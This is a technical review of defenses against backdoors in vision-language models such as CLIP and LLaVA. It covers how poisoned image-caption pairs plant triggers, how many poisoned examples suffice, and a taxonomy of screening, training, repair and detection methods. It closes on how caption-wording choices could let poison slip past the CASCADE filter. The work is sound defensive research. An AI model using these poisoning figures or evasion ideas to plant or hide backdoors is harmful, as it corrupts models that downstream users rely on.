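# Backdoor defenses for vision-language models, grouped by stage and by what they require

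## How a vision-language model is backdoored, and how defenses are scored

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that processes images and text together. VLMs sort photographs, search image collections, write captions and answer questions about pictures. A backdoor is hidden behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a signal called the trigger. The attacker chooses both the trigger and the target, which is the output or concept the model should produce in response. The backdoored model performs about as well as a clean one on all other inputs, so ordinary testing does not expose it.

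Researchers have studied backdoors in image classifiers since at least 2017. VLMs give attackers more opportunities because they train on huge collections of web data that nobody checks in full, developers build them from parts that other people trained, and many answer in free text rather than with a fixed label. Defenders can intervene at five points, from the training data to the individual inputs a deployed model receives, and their options at each point depend on how the model works and how the attacker inserted the backdoor.

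### Dual encoders and generative VLMs

A dual encoder has two networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a vector, called an embedding, in a shared space, so a program can compare a picture with a sentence directly. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced the best-known example, CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP compares embeddings by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. CLIP first scales every embedding to length one, so the cosine equals the dot product (*Generative Models*, 2026).

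Training proceeds in batches. From a batch of N pairs, the program computes the similarity of every image to every caption, N × N values in all. N of these belong to real pairs and the rest to mismatches. The contrastive objective raises the first group and lowers the second. For image i, with s_ij as its similarity to caption j, the loss is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

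where τ, the temperature, sets how sharply the loss reacts to small differences in similarity. A matching loss compares each caption with all N images, and the total is the average of the two directions. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs. The objective contains no class labels and no test of whether a caption is true. Its only evidence is that an image and a caption arrived together.

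A trained dual encoder can classify images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes one caption per class, such as "A photo of a cat" and "A photo of a dog", and the text encoder embeds each caption. The model then assigns an image to the class whose caption embedding is closest to the image's embedding. CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labeled training images.

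Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built LLaVA, a widely used generative VLM (one that writes text), from three parts. CLIP's image encoder turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors. A projector, which was a single matrix in the first version, converts these into vectors of the size that the language model uses for words. The language model then takes the converted image vectors and the user's question as one sequence and writes the answer a word or word-piece at a time. Liu and colleagues first trained only the projector, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, and then the projector and language model together, on 158,000 examples of instructions with answers. They kept the image encoder frozen throughout, so its weights never changed. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes the same three-part design with a small multilayer network as the projector, and calls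 it a minimal template for models of this kind.

### A deer captioned as a cat

*When Modalities Fail to Tango* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a backdoor with a photograph of a deer, originally captioned "A deer with a white background". The attacker adds a mark to the image and replaces the caption with "An image of cat".

Contrastive training treats this pair like any other, raising the similarity between the marked deer and the cat caption and lowering the similarity between the marked deer and every other caption in the batch. If the training set holds many such pairs, with different pictures but the same mark and the same kind of caption, the mark becomes the one feature of those images that predicts the text. The image encoder then learns to place any image with the mark near captions about cats. In zero-shot classification, a marked picture of a truck will match "A photo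 of a cat" best. Unmarked deer still land near deer captions because many correctly captioned pairs keep them there.

The attacker has less control here than over a labeled dataset, where a wrong label directly teaches a wrong answer. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) points out that training can reduce the loss on a poisoned pair by moving either the image's embedding or the caption's, and only one of these creates the intended backdoor. When the attack succeeds, images with the trigger have unusually similar embeddings. In one of the paper's backdoored models, pairs of images with the trigger had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for pairs of ordinary images.

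Their experiments also showed how little poisoned data an attacker needs. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP models on a set of 3 million captioned web images and altered 300 of them, a rate of 0.01%. The trigger then worked about half the time in zero-shot classification, with no statistically significant loss of accuracy on clean images. Comparable attacks on ordinary classifiers had needed to poison about 1% of the data. (A still lower figure from the same work, three images in 3 million, concerns targeted poisoning, in which the attacker wants the model to misread one particular image and uses no trigger.)

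The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the dataset. With 300 of them, the attack was about equally strong whether the dataset held 50,000 images or 3 million. Poisoning rates are therefore a poor guide to danger when datasets differ in size. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on generative VLMs, mostly uses a rate of about 1%, a hundred times the rate in the 3-million-image dataset. But its fine-tuning set has only about 20,000 examples, so about 200 are poisoned, fewer than in the CLIP experiment.

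Triggers can sit in the image, the text, or both, and their strength varies widely. In *BackdoorVLM*, phrases or odd tokens in the user's question made LLaVA refuse 100% of the time at the 1% rate. A small image patch never triggered a refusal at that rate, but did so more than 99% of the time at 5%. Even a defense that does nothing would look perfect if tested against the patch at the 1% rate. When attackers trained LLaVA on a trigger with a text half and an image half, the text half alone was usually enough to activate the backdoor, while the image half alone mostly had no effect, so a defender who inspects only images could miss such a backdoor.

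### Three routes into a model

Poisoning the training data requires the least from the attacker, who contributes examples but does not control training. Web-scale datasets make this easy because their builders collect images and captions from public pages without human review.

A dishonest trainer who fine-tunes a model and publishes it as a checkpoint, a saved set of weights that others can download, has much more power because they can choose the training objective as well as the data. People who download the checkpoint usually don't see the data used to train it. *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual objective for such an attack. One term ties triggered inputs to the target, and another preserves how the model treats clean inputs, which protects normal performance and so helps hide the backdoor. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language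 Models* (Lyu, 2025) shows that the trainer can backdoor models that write captions and answer questions without their original training data.

The third route is to edit a finished model's weights directly. *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that AI agents can backdoor VLMs this way without any training. Such an attack leaves no poisoned examples to find and no training run to monitor, so the defender can examine only the weights and the model's behavior.

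### How backdoors spread through shared encoders

Training a good image encoder is expensive, so most developers download one. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) notes that the builders of LLaVA and similar models kept the downloaded encoder frozen because further training might have damaged it. A backdoor in a frozen encoder passes unchanged into every model built on it, even if the developer trains the projector and language model only on clean data, because that training doesn't change the encoder's weights. The encoder alone can carry a backdoor. When *BackdoorVLM* fine-tuned only LLaVA's image encoder, on data with 5% poisoned examples, the trigger produced the attacker's refusal message 99.8% of the time.

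Text encoders spread backdoors in the same way, since the same encoders are used for image search, image generation and zero-shot classification. In *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, Kuniyilh and Machacy (2026) explain that the backdoor distorts the embeddings themselves, so it can affect any task that uses them.

Not every backdoor carries over at full strength, though. Carlini and Terzis found that a trigger could work in zero-shot classification but fail against a separate classifier trained on the same encoder's embeddings. Liu and Zhang applied two data-poisoning attacks to CLIP encoders and measured how far the trigger moved an image's embedding toward that of a chosen target image. Average similarity rose by at most about 0.03. A poisoned encoder that reliably makes a classifier label trucks as cats may therefore give an attacker little control over the details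 of what a generative VLM writes.

### Why classifier defenses transfer badly

Many older defenses assume a model with a fixed list of classes. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that makes the model assign any image to that class. A class that needs an unusually small pattern is suspect. An image encoder has no classes to search, so Liu and Zhang rule out Neural Cleanse and a related tool, ABS. Wang and colleagues also list both among the methods that fail to generalize to models such as CLIP.

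Backdoor detectors designed for image-only models can fail even when a dual encoder is used as a classifier. Some developers adapt CLIP by prompt tuning, which replaces fixed wording such as "a photo of a" with vectors learned from data. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) observes that image-only detectors look for the backdoor in the image embedding, on the assumption that it alone determines the class. In a backdoored prompt-tuned CLIP, the embeddings of the class captions shift while the image embedding stays nearly the same, so these detectors examine the wrong embedding.

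With generative VLMs, the defender often does not know what kind of output to look for. *BackdoorVLM* distinguishes five targets. The model may refuse to answer, add the attacker's text to an otherwise normal answer, comply with harmful requests it would normally decline, swap one concept for another, or describe every triggered image as if it were a different picture. A fixed refusal message is easy to spot once it appears, but fluent, wrong descriptions are much harder to spot. *Phantasia* (2026) draws attention to attacks whose output is natural text that varies with the input, so a defender cannot detect them by looking for a repeated phrase.

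*A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense* (2026) gives two reasons why repair is also delicate. At poisoning rates around 5%, only a small part of the training signal comes from the backdoor, which weakens defenses that depend on the proportion of poisoned samples. And because the model can produce almost any sentence, suppressing the backdoor aggressively can put much of its normal behavior at risk.

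### The measures

Researchers score defenses with a few metrics. In the table, a "bad" item is a poisoned training example, a triggered input or a backdoored model, depending on what the defense examines.

| Measure | Meaning | A good defense has |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (ASR) | Share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's target | a low value |
| Clean performance | Quality on untriggered inputs: accuracy, or a captioning or question-answering score | a value close to that of a clean model |
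| True positive rate (TPR) | Share of bad items that the detector flags | a high value |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Share of clean items that the detector flags | a low value |
| AUROC | Probability that a random bad item gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one | a value near 1 (0.5 is guessing) |
| FPR at 100% TPR | False positive rate once the threshold is loose enough to catch every bad item | a low value |
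| F1 | Harmonic mean of TPR and precision, the share of flagged items that are truly bad | a value near 1 (or 100%) |

Attack success rate is hard to interpret without a baseline, so *BackdoorVLM* reports it with and without the trigger, and for an unpoisoned model. In the jailbreak test, the unpoisoned LLaVA complied with 35.6% of the harmful requests. A version poisoned with an image patch complied with 32.3% when the patch was present and 26.1% when it was absent, which is weak evidence of a backdoor.

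Clean performance is usually measured with CIDEr for captions, which compares a model's wording with captions that people wrote, and with the VQA score for questions, which measures agreement with human answers. After fine-tuning on poisoned data, LLaVA's CIDEr rose from 106.1 to about 126 even though the model had not become better at seeing, and its VQA score slipped from 76.7 to about 75. *BackdoorVLM* warns that CIDEr swings widely when fine-tuning changes the format and style of answers, so a steady or rising CIDEr does not prove that a repaired model is unharmed.

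ASR and clean accuracy have to be read together, because a defense can lower both. Chen and colleagues developed a two-stage detector for poisoned image-caption pairs and trained CLIP on the data it kept. The first stage alone cut ASR to zero for seven of nine attacks, but it kept so few clean pairs that average ImageNet accuracy was about 30%, compared with almost 60% for a model trained on clean data. With both stages, accuracy was 58.17% and average ASR was 0.12%.

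For detectors, AUROC summarizes performance over all possible thresholds, so it can be high even when a few poisoned pairs are hard to detect. Chen and colleagues tested an older filter that flags pairs whose image and caption embeddings lie far apart. Against BadNets, a basic patch attack, its AUROC was 0.9964, but catching every poisoned pair meant also flagging 34.11% of the clean ones. Since a few hundred remaining poisoned pairs can be enough for a backdoor, the FPR at full detection is often more informative than AUROC. At low poisoning rates, even a modest FPR can remove more clean pairs than poisoned ones.

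The two numbers can also be used to check published results, because AUROC can never be lower than one minus the FPR at 100% TPR. In the same comparison, a competing detector called DAO has an FPR of 2.06% at full detection against BadNets, which implies an AUROC of at least 0.979, but the reported AUROC is 0.9527. The two figures cannot both come from the same scores on the same data, so at least one of them needs an explanation before it is used to rank DAO.

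Papers often report F1 for detectors that classify whole models. Wang and colleagues report an F1 of 89.90% over 3,600 backdoored and benign models. Unlike TPR and FPR, F1 depends on the share of tested models that are backdoored. A detector that catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones has an F1 of 90% when half the models are backdoored, and about 15% when one in a hundred is.

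## Five points at which a defense can act

The defenses someone can use depend on what they can access. A company that trains its own model has the dataset and controls the training run. Someone who downloads a checkpoint usually has only the weights. A customer who queries someone else's model through an API sees only the inputs and replies. *Test-Time Multimodal Backdoor Detection by Contrastive Prompting* (2024) argues that, because of this limited access, users of third-party models and APIs cannot apply defenses built for pre-training or fine-tuning. That is true of API customers, but someone with a downloaded checkpoint can still fine-tune it.

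The available defenses differ in what they examine or change, which can be a dataset, a training run, a set of weights or a single input. They also differ in whether they return a verdict on that object or a changed version of it. The output column below lists what each kind of defense produces when it succeeds.

| Group | Input | Output | Moment of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data screening | A training set that may contain poisoned examples | A list of suspect examples, and the training set without them | Before the final training run |
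| Robust training | A suspect training set and control of the training procedure | A model that has not learned the backdoor | During training |
| Model fine-tuning (repair) | Trained weights that may contain a backdoor | Changed weights without the backdoor | After training, usually before use |
| Model detection | A finished model | A verdict on the model: backdoored or clean | After training, usually before use |
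| Inference-time detection | One query (an image, a text or both) and the running model | A verdict on the query: triggered or clean | At every query |

Input purification shares the fifth point of action with inference-time detection because both act on a single query while the model is in use. Unlike detection, it returns a cleaned version of the query or cleans the model's internal processing of it, and it often gives no verdict.

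For datasets, it matters little whether a defense returns a verdict or a changed object, because the defender can delete a flagged image-caption pair and leave the rest as they were. A backdoor is harder to remove from a model's weights. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes two options for the user of a flagged model, which are to reject it or try to fix it. Fixing it is a separate technical problem, and the attempt can fail or damage the model even when the verdict was right. This is the main reason to treat model detection and repair separately.

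Three requirements apply across the groups. Internal access is how much of the model the defender can see: only its outputs, its scores or embeddings, its activations (intermediate values), or its weights and gradients. The clean data requirement is the set of trusted, unpoisoned examples a defense needs. Training dependency is whether a defense needs control of the original training run, further training of the model, or training of a separate helper model.

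### Where the grouping comes from

The parts of this scheme predate research on VLM backdoors. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) divided defenses into those that detect poisoning in the data or the model, those that repair a poisoned model, and those that train robustly. *Backdoor Attack with Sparse and Invisible Trigger* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2023) matched four kinds of defense for image classifiers to four stages: filtering training samples during data collection, suppressing the poison during training, removing the backdoor at deployment, and catching triggered inputs during inference. It did not list model detection separately. *BackdoorBox* (2023), a software toolbox, did include "model diagnosis", but its "sample diagnosis" category covered both training examples and live inputs.

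*BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) brings the five groups together for models like CLIP. It presents a new attack and tests it against 19 defenses, grouped by stage. The paper divides training-time defenses into data screening and robust training, and model-based defenses into fine-tuning and detection. Its only inference-time group is sample detection.

The same table's columns for internal information, clean data and training dependency are less reliable than the grouping. The internal information column is marked "no" for all 19 methods. Yet Liang and colleagues ran plain fine-tuning by updating every weight in both encoders, which requires access to the weights. They also write that model detection usually needs some access to the model.

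Other papers also use five categories, but different ones. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022) lists detection, preprocessing, model reconstruction, trigger synthesis and poison suppression. Its detection category covers both suspect models and suspect samples. *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) uses five stages of a model's life: pre-training, training, post-training, deployment and inference. One task in its post-training stage is model detection, which takes a trained model and an optional reserved dataset and returns a verdict.

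### What rival groupings separate and merge

Four other sources use different categories, so how a defense is classified depends on the source. *BDetCLIP* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the contrastive-prompting paper, includes a figure of four kinds of defense for CLIP. Wang and colleagues, whose AMDET method detects backdoors in text encoders, sort defenses into dataset, input and model levels. *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model*, by Rong, Huang and colleagues, divides them into pre-processing, model sanitization and trigger detection. The taxonomy of adversarial machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes four classes of mitigation for backdoor poisoning. The table shows where each kind of defense falls.

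| Kind of defense | Niu and colleagues (figure) | Wang and colleagues | Rong and colleagues | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data screening | No category | Dataset level | No category | Training data sanitization |
| Robust training | Robust contrastive learning | Dataset level | No category | No separate class for backdoors |
| Repair | Fine-tuning | Model level | Model sanitization | Model inspection and sanitization |
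| Model detection | Detecting a backdoored CLIP | Model level | No category | Trigger reconstruction; model inspection and sanitization |
| Inference-time detection | Test-time sample detection | Input level | Trigger detection | No category |
| Input purification | No category | Input level | Pre-processing | No category |

The figure by Niu and colleagues separates repair from model detection but has no category for data screening. Their text also lists backdoor defenses in general, and that list includes data cleaning but puts mitigation, detection and trigger inversion (searching for an input pattern that makes a model behave as if backdoored) into a single post-training category. Together, the figure and the list contain all five groups.

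Wang and colleagues put data screening and robust training on one level, which makes practical sense because both fail when the dataset is private. Their model level is harder to justify because it includes both CleanCLIP, which fine-tunes a model on clean data, and DECREE, which detects whether an image encoder is backdoored. Tests of CleanCLIP have to report ASR and clean performance, while tests of DECREE have to report true and false positive rates, so no single metric can rank the two.

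Rong and colleagues separate cleaning every query from picking out the bad ones, which the input level combines. They also classify defenses by the access they need (white-box, gray-box or black-box), separately from what they do. Their three categories leave out defenses that work on the training set, although the attacker in their setting uploads poisoned data to a company that fine-tunes models for customers.

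NIST puts trigger reconstruction in its own class, a grouping by technique rather than by stage as in the other schemes. Reconstructing a trigger can help a defender detect a backdoor or repair the model, so a user can't tell from the technique alone which result a defense will provide. NIST discusses robust training under a different threat, availability poisoning, in which the attacker tries to ruin the model's performance on all inputs.

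Certified defenses, NIST's remaining class, come with a mathematical guarantee. One approach splits the training data into separate parts and trains a model on each, which limits the influence of any poisoned example. This approach is a form of robust training if defenses are grouped by what they act on and what they produce. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists certification as a possible goal for a defender, alongside detection, localization and repair. Treating certification as a goal seems better than treating it as a separate class, because a guarantee concerns the strength of the evidence that a defense works and could in principle accompany a defense at any stage.

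A more thorough solution is to replace the single list with several separate scales. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviews 183 papers on backdoor defenses and classifies each defense by stage (before, during or after training), domain (inputs, features or parameters), whether it runs online or offline, and task (finding malicious samples, detecting a backdoor or removing one). Nothing gets merged this way, but the scales allow 54 combinations, some of them impossible, such as removing a backdoor from an untrained model.

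Grouping defenses by stage alone is too coarse. By their count, nearly 60% of the defenses act after training and 33% during it, while few act before it. A three-stage scheme would therefore put more than half the field into one category, mixing defenses that make repairs with those that give verdicts. The two questions above divide that category and keep the list short enough to use.

Researchers have not settled on any of these schemes. *FreqDoor* (September 2026) groups defenses into input preprocessing, model inspection, feature-distribution analysis and robustness-oriented training. Feature-distribution analysis refers to the evidence a method uses, which could come from a training set, a finished model or a live query.

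### Placing methods on the boundary

Many methods combine steps from several groups. They can be classified by what the defender keeps at the end, not by anything they build and discard along the way. When the defender keeps a filtered dataset, the method is data screening, however much computation the filter took. When the defender keeps a model, the method is a repair if the weights already contained the backdoor when the defense began, and robust training otherwise.

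**Screening that trains first.** PSBD, one of the screening methods that Liang and colleagues list, needs a trained model to score training examples. It measures how far the model's prediction for each example shifts under random disturbances. A defender who has only the suspect dataset must first train on it, and the resulting model may well be backdoored. The defender uses this model only to find suspect examples, then discards it and trains again on the remaining data. PSBD therefore counts as data screening, and this classification has a practical basis because the discarded model never reaches a user. But the usual label of "pre-training defense" fits poorly because PSBD can require a full training run first.

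Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) can be robust training or repair, depending on whether the model it starts from is already poisoned. *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) describes ABL as isolating suspicious examples during training by their loss and then reversing the learning on them, which makes it robust training. Liang and colleagues also classify it as robust training, but in their experiments they applied it for ten rounds to a model that was already poisoned, which is repair.

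UBT, a method that makes a model unlearn suspicious examples, is classified even less consistently. Liang and colleagues list it as robust training and run it on a poisoned model, while Wang and colleagues list it as an input-level defense because it uses similarity scores to tell malicious samples from benign ones. Under the rule, the version Liang and colleagues ran is a repair, since it starts from backdoored weights and changes them.

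The line between robust training and repair is partly a convention. A developer can pause a training run, save a checkpoint and resume with a new objective. If the model already has a backdoor at that point, the rest of the run counts as repair under the rule, although the developer would probably call the whole run training.

**Weight edits without training.** The "model fine-tuning" group is conventionally named after its most common method, but some of its methods don't train the model further. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) compares its own method with four older ones on generative VLMs. One continues training on clean data. Another, Fine-Pruning, removes dormant neurons and then fine-tunes. CLP only removes channels with a high spectral norm, a measure of how strongly a channel can amplify its input. Direct edits belong with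 repair because all of these methods take in a suspect model and return a changed one, and all are judged on attack success and clean performance.

An edit can also need something that the three requirements do not quite cover. *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds the channels in a VLM's projector that react most strongly to small disturbances and resets them to their pretrained values. The defender therefore needs a trustworthy copy of the projector from before the poisoned fine-tuning. A company that did the fine-tuning itself will probably have one, but a person who downloaded only the finished model may not.

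**Cleaning without flagging.** Compressing every incoming image as a JPEG may destroy a trigger without revealing whether there was one. *Trojaning semi-supervised learning model via poisoning wild images on the web* (2023) calls such methods "blind defense", a category that covers uniform operations on both examples and models. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) similarly uses "blind backdoor removal" for repairs made without first checking the model. It is useful to know that a method is blind, but the two questions divide blind methods into input purification, which treats a query, and repair, which changes the model.

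Purification is conventionally placed at the same point as inference-time detection, but the two need different measures. A purifier that does not flag inputs has no false positive rate. Its drawback is any quality the model loses on clean queries, all of which pass through the purifier.

The difference between purification and repair can be even smaller. Suppose a defender wants to disable one channel of a network. Deleting the channel's weights from the checkpoint is repair, and setting its output to zero at every query is purification. Both produce the same answers, but only the repair changes the saved file, so anyone who later copies the checkpoint gets the repair but not the purifier.

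Descriptions of published methods also blur this boundary. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) describes CleanerCLIP as feature-level purification that uses internal activations, but Liang and colleagues implemented it as further training on clean pairs for ten epochs (full passes over the data). A defense that leaves the user with retrained weights is a repair, so CleanerCLIP is one regardless of how training changes the features.

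**Prompt tuning with frozen weights.** A defender can freeze the model and learn a few prompt vectors that weaken the backdoor. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) lists prompting alongside fine-tuning as a way to mitigate a backdoor in a given language model. The same grouping works for VLMs if the defender reuses one learned prompt for every query, because the prompt then acts as a small set of added weights. If the system generates a new prompt for each query, the method is purification, because it changes the query.

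Counting a saved prompt as part of the model is the most debatable of these conventions. The encoder still contains the backdoor, and another application that uses the encoder without the prompt is unprotected. A claim that prompt tuning has repaired a model should therefore apply only to the model when used with that prompt.

**Methods with two outputs.** Some systems both report whether a model has a backdoor and produce a changed model. NIST gives the example of DeepInspect, which learns what likely triggers look like and then patches the model to remove them. Such a system belongs under both model detection and repair. Each part needs its own test because the patch may leave the backdoor working even when the detector is accurate, or may work well even when the detector flags every model.

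## Data screening: finding poisoned examples before they are learned

A person would notice that the marked deer from the opening example doesn't match its new caption, "An image of cat". Nobody can check millions of pairs by eye, but a dual encoder can score how well each image matches its caption. The simplest filter embeds each image and its caption, computes their cosine similarity, and discards the pairs with the lowest values. Chen and colleagues trace this filter to a 2023 paper by Yang and colleagues, *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*.

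The filter needs an encoder that has not learned the backdoor, because training on poisoned pairs raises the similarity between their images and captions. Even with such an encoder, many clean pairs can score low because their captions describe the image badly, for example by naming an event or a product instead of what is visible. Some poisoned pairs can score high because the false caption happens to be nearly right, as when an attacker adds the trigger to a photograph of a fox and captions it as a cat. Chen and colleagues found that the similarity distributions of poisoned and clean pairs overlap substantially. Within the overlap, tightening the threshold to remove more poisoned pairs also discards more clean ones.

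They measured the effect on CC3M, a collection of about 3.3 million captioned web images, with 0.5% of the pairs poisoned. On average across nine attacks, the filter had to flag 45.84% of the clean pairs before it caught every poisoned one. In a separate comparison on five of the attacks, it caught between 88% and 94% of the poisoned pairs. Since 0.5% of 3.3 million is 16,500, roughly 1,100 to 2,000 poisoned pairs stayed in the data, more than the 300 that Carlini and Terzis needed for a trigger that worked half the time.

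### Isolated images

A defender can also look for poisoned images by comparing each image's embedding with those of other images, ignoring captions. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) first train CLIP on the suspect dataset so that any trigger affects the embeddings. Images with the trigger then form a tight cluster far from the clean images.

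The detector compares each image with a random batch rather than the whole dataset, where poisoned images in a tight cluster would have close neighbors and would not stand out. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a poisoned image in a batch of 1,024 has about a 90% chance of being the only one, so its nearest neighbors are clean images that are far away.

The simplest score is the distance from an image to its k-th nearest neighbor, written d_k. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) compares this distance with the same distance for each of the neighbors. For an image q whose k nearest neighbors form the set N_k(q),

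$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(q)} \frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

If d_k is 0.8 for the image and 0.4 for every neighbor, the score is 2. An image in an evenly populated region scores about 1. DAO, the alternative method in the comparison by Chen and colleagues, raises each ratio to a power that depends on how quickly the number of points grows with distance around that neighbor.

On CC3M, with a ResNet-50 image encoder (an older convolutional design) and poisoning rates between 0.01% and 0.1%, DAO had an AUROC of at least 0.97 against nine backdoor attacks and one targeted poisoning attack. With a vision transformer (ViT-B/16), its AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.98, and the refinements did not always help. Against a trigger blended over the whole image, plain d_k scored 0.997 and DAO 0.845. Huang and colleagues suggest screening with a ResNet-50 and then training the developer's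 preferred encoder on the cleaned data.

Removing the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and retraining from scratch reduced attack success to below 1% for all but two of the attacks, with little change in clean accuracy. Scoring CC3M took 15 minutes on four GPUs, but the training run that must come before it took around 100 GPU-hours.

Clean accuracy survived such heavy filtering partly because CC3M contains a lot of junk. Among the highest-scoring images were placeholders reading "this image is no longer available", still paired with the captions of the lost pictures. A group of similar images, all captioned "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon", appeared 798 times, well above the 300 examples in the Carlini and Terzis experiment.

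Huang and colleagues suspected an accidental backdoor and used trigger inversion to look for it. The recovered patterns steered 92% of ImageNet test images to the cake caption in their own CLIP model and 99% in a public OpenCLIP model. Optimized patterns can sometimes steer clean models too, so the success rates alone don't prove there is a backdoor. Together with the repeated caption, though, they are good evidence that ordinary web duplication can plant a trigger without an attacker.

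The isolation argument should weaken as poisoning rates rise. At a 10% rate, a batch of 1,024 images contains about 100 poisoned ones, so a poisoned image's sixteenth-nearest neighbor would probably be poisoned too. But Huang and colleagues report that detection still works at that rate, which isolation cannot explain with such a small neighborhood.

Results from generative VLMs are less encouraging. In *MTAttack*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) optimized four triggers at once, each with its own target, and ran the density detector on LLaVA's fine-tuning data, where it had an AUROC of 0.69. After they removed the most suspicious 20% of examples, the attack still succeeded 96.80% of the time, compared with 98.13% before. A method that works well on a huge pretraining set with a low poisoning rate may therefore do little for a small fine-tuning set.

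### CASCADE: testing captions against likely poison

CASCADE, which Chen and colleagues published in August 2026, returns to the mismatch between image and caption but gives each image its own baseline. A ready-made captioning model converts the image embedding into the embedding of a caption that would suit the picture. CASCADE then computes two cosine similarities, one between the image and this generated caption (κ_gen) and one between the image and the caption in the dataset (κ_orig). The consistency score is the gap between them:

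$$\Delta = |\kappa_{gen} - \kappa_{orig}|$$

An example with invented numbers shows why the baseline helps. Suppose the deer photograph has a similarity of 0.31 to its generated caption and 0.12 to the cat caption, a gap of 0.19. A blurry but correctly captioned photograph might have a similarity of 0.18 to its generated caption and 0.15 to its original one, a gap of only 0.03. The old filter uses only the similarities to the original captions, 0.12 and 0.15, which would barely separate the two pairs.

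CASCADE next fits a Gaussian mixture to all the gaps, modeling their distribution as a sum of three bell curves. It puts a pair straight into the benign set if the pair has a probability above 0.8 of belonging to the curve with the smallest average gap. The 100 pairs with the largest gaps become a reference set of likely poison, and the remaining pairs stay undecided.

For the undecided pairs, CASCADE compares only the captions. An attacker who wants images with the trigger to be embedded near cats tends to write many captions about cats, often from the same few templates, so their embeddings cluster. Each undecided caption gets a nonconformity score, equal to one minus its average cosine similarity to the reference captions. A low score means the caption resembles the likely poison. CASCADE scores each reference caption the same way against the other 99.

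Conformal prediction, a general statistical technique for attaching error rates to such scores, turns them into a p-value. With q reference scores α₁, …, α_q and a score α for the caption under test,

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : \alpha_i \geq \alpha\}}{q + 1}$$

For example, nine reference captions might have scores of 0.08, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13, 0.15, 0.16, 0.18 and 0.22. An undecided caption, "a photo of a cat", scores 0.14. Four reference scores are at least that high, so p = (1 + 4)/10 = 0.5, and the caption looks like a member of the poisoned group. Another caption, "Boats in a harbor", scores 0.61. No reference score is that high, so p = 1/10 = 0.1.

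The null hypothesis is that the pair is poisoned, so a small p-value is evidence that it is clean. CASCADE accepts a pair as benign when p is at or below a chosen level ε. At ε = 0.1, the boats pass and the cat does not. With only nine references, p cannot fall below 0.1, so no pair could pass at ε = 0.05. With 100 references, the minimum p is 1/101, or just under 0.01.

On CC3M at 0.5% poisoning, CASCADE averaged a 5.79% false positive rate at full detection and an AUROC of 0.9867 over the nine attacks. Its AUROC was 0.9999 against seven of them, but 0.9358 against BadCLIP, which optimizes its trigger in CLIP's embedding space, and 0.9453 against LC, a label-consistent attack. DAO had the second-lowest average false positive rate, 7.85%, but its average AUROC of 0.9294 was below the similarity filter's 0.9614. DAO's two figures for the blended attack contradict each other in the same way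 as those for BadNets.

The caption test matters most in hard cases such as BadCLIP. When Chen and colleagues trained only on the benign set from the mixture split, BadCLIP still succeeded 89.27% of the time. Adding the caption test reduced that to 0.26%.

The CASCADE experiments almost certainly start from pretrained weights, because their models reach nearly 60% accuracy on ImageNet, while those that Huang and colleagues trained from scratch on CC3M reach about 17%. A few missed examples may do less damage to a pretrained model than to one that learns everything from the poisoned set, so these success rates may not hold for training from scratch.

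### Whether the extreme cases represent the rest

Conformal prediction is attractive because it guarantees that the probability of a poisoned pair passing as benign is at most ε. This guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that if the pair under test is poisoned, its score must be as likely as any reference score to hold any given rank.

CASCADE chooses its reference pairs because they are extreme. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a random sample and call the random-sampling assumption idealized. They defend it by measuring purity, the share of reference pairs that are poisoned, which was between 92% and 98% for eight attacks, but they leave out LC. Even a set made up entirely of poisoned pairs could be unrepresentative of the other poisoned pairs.

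The effect of the selection depends on how the attacker writes captions. The gap depends on both the image and the caption, but the p-value depends only on the caption. If the attacker pairs near-identical captions with random images, the examples with the largest gaps are mostly those whose images look least like cats. Their captions are then close to a random sample, so the premise roughly holds.

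Suppose instead that half the poisoned captions name a cat, while the rest mention only fur and whiskers. The captions that name a cat would probably match most pictures less well than the others and fill the reference set. The others would then seem unlike the reference captions, receive small p-values, and be classified as benign.

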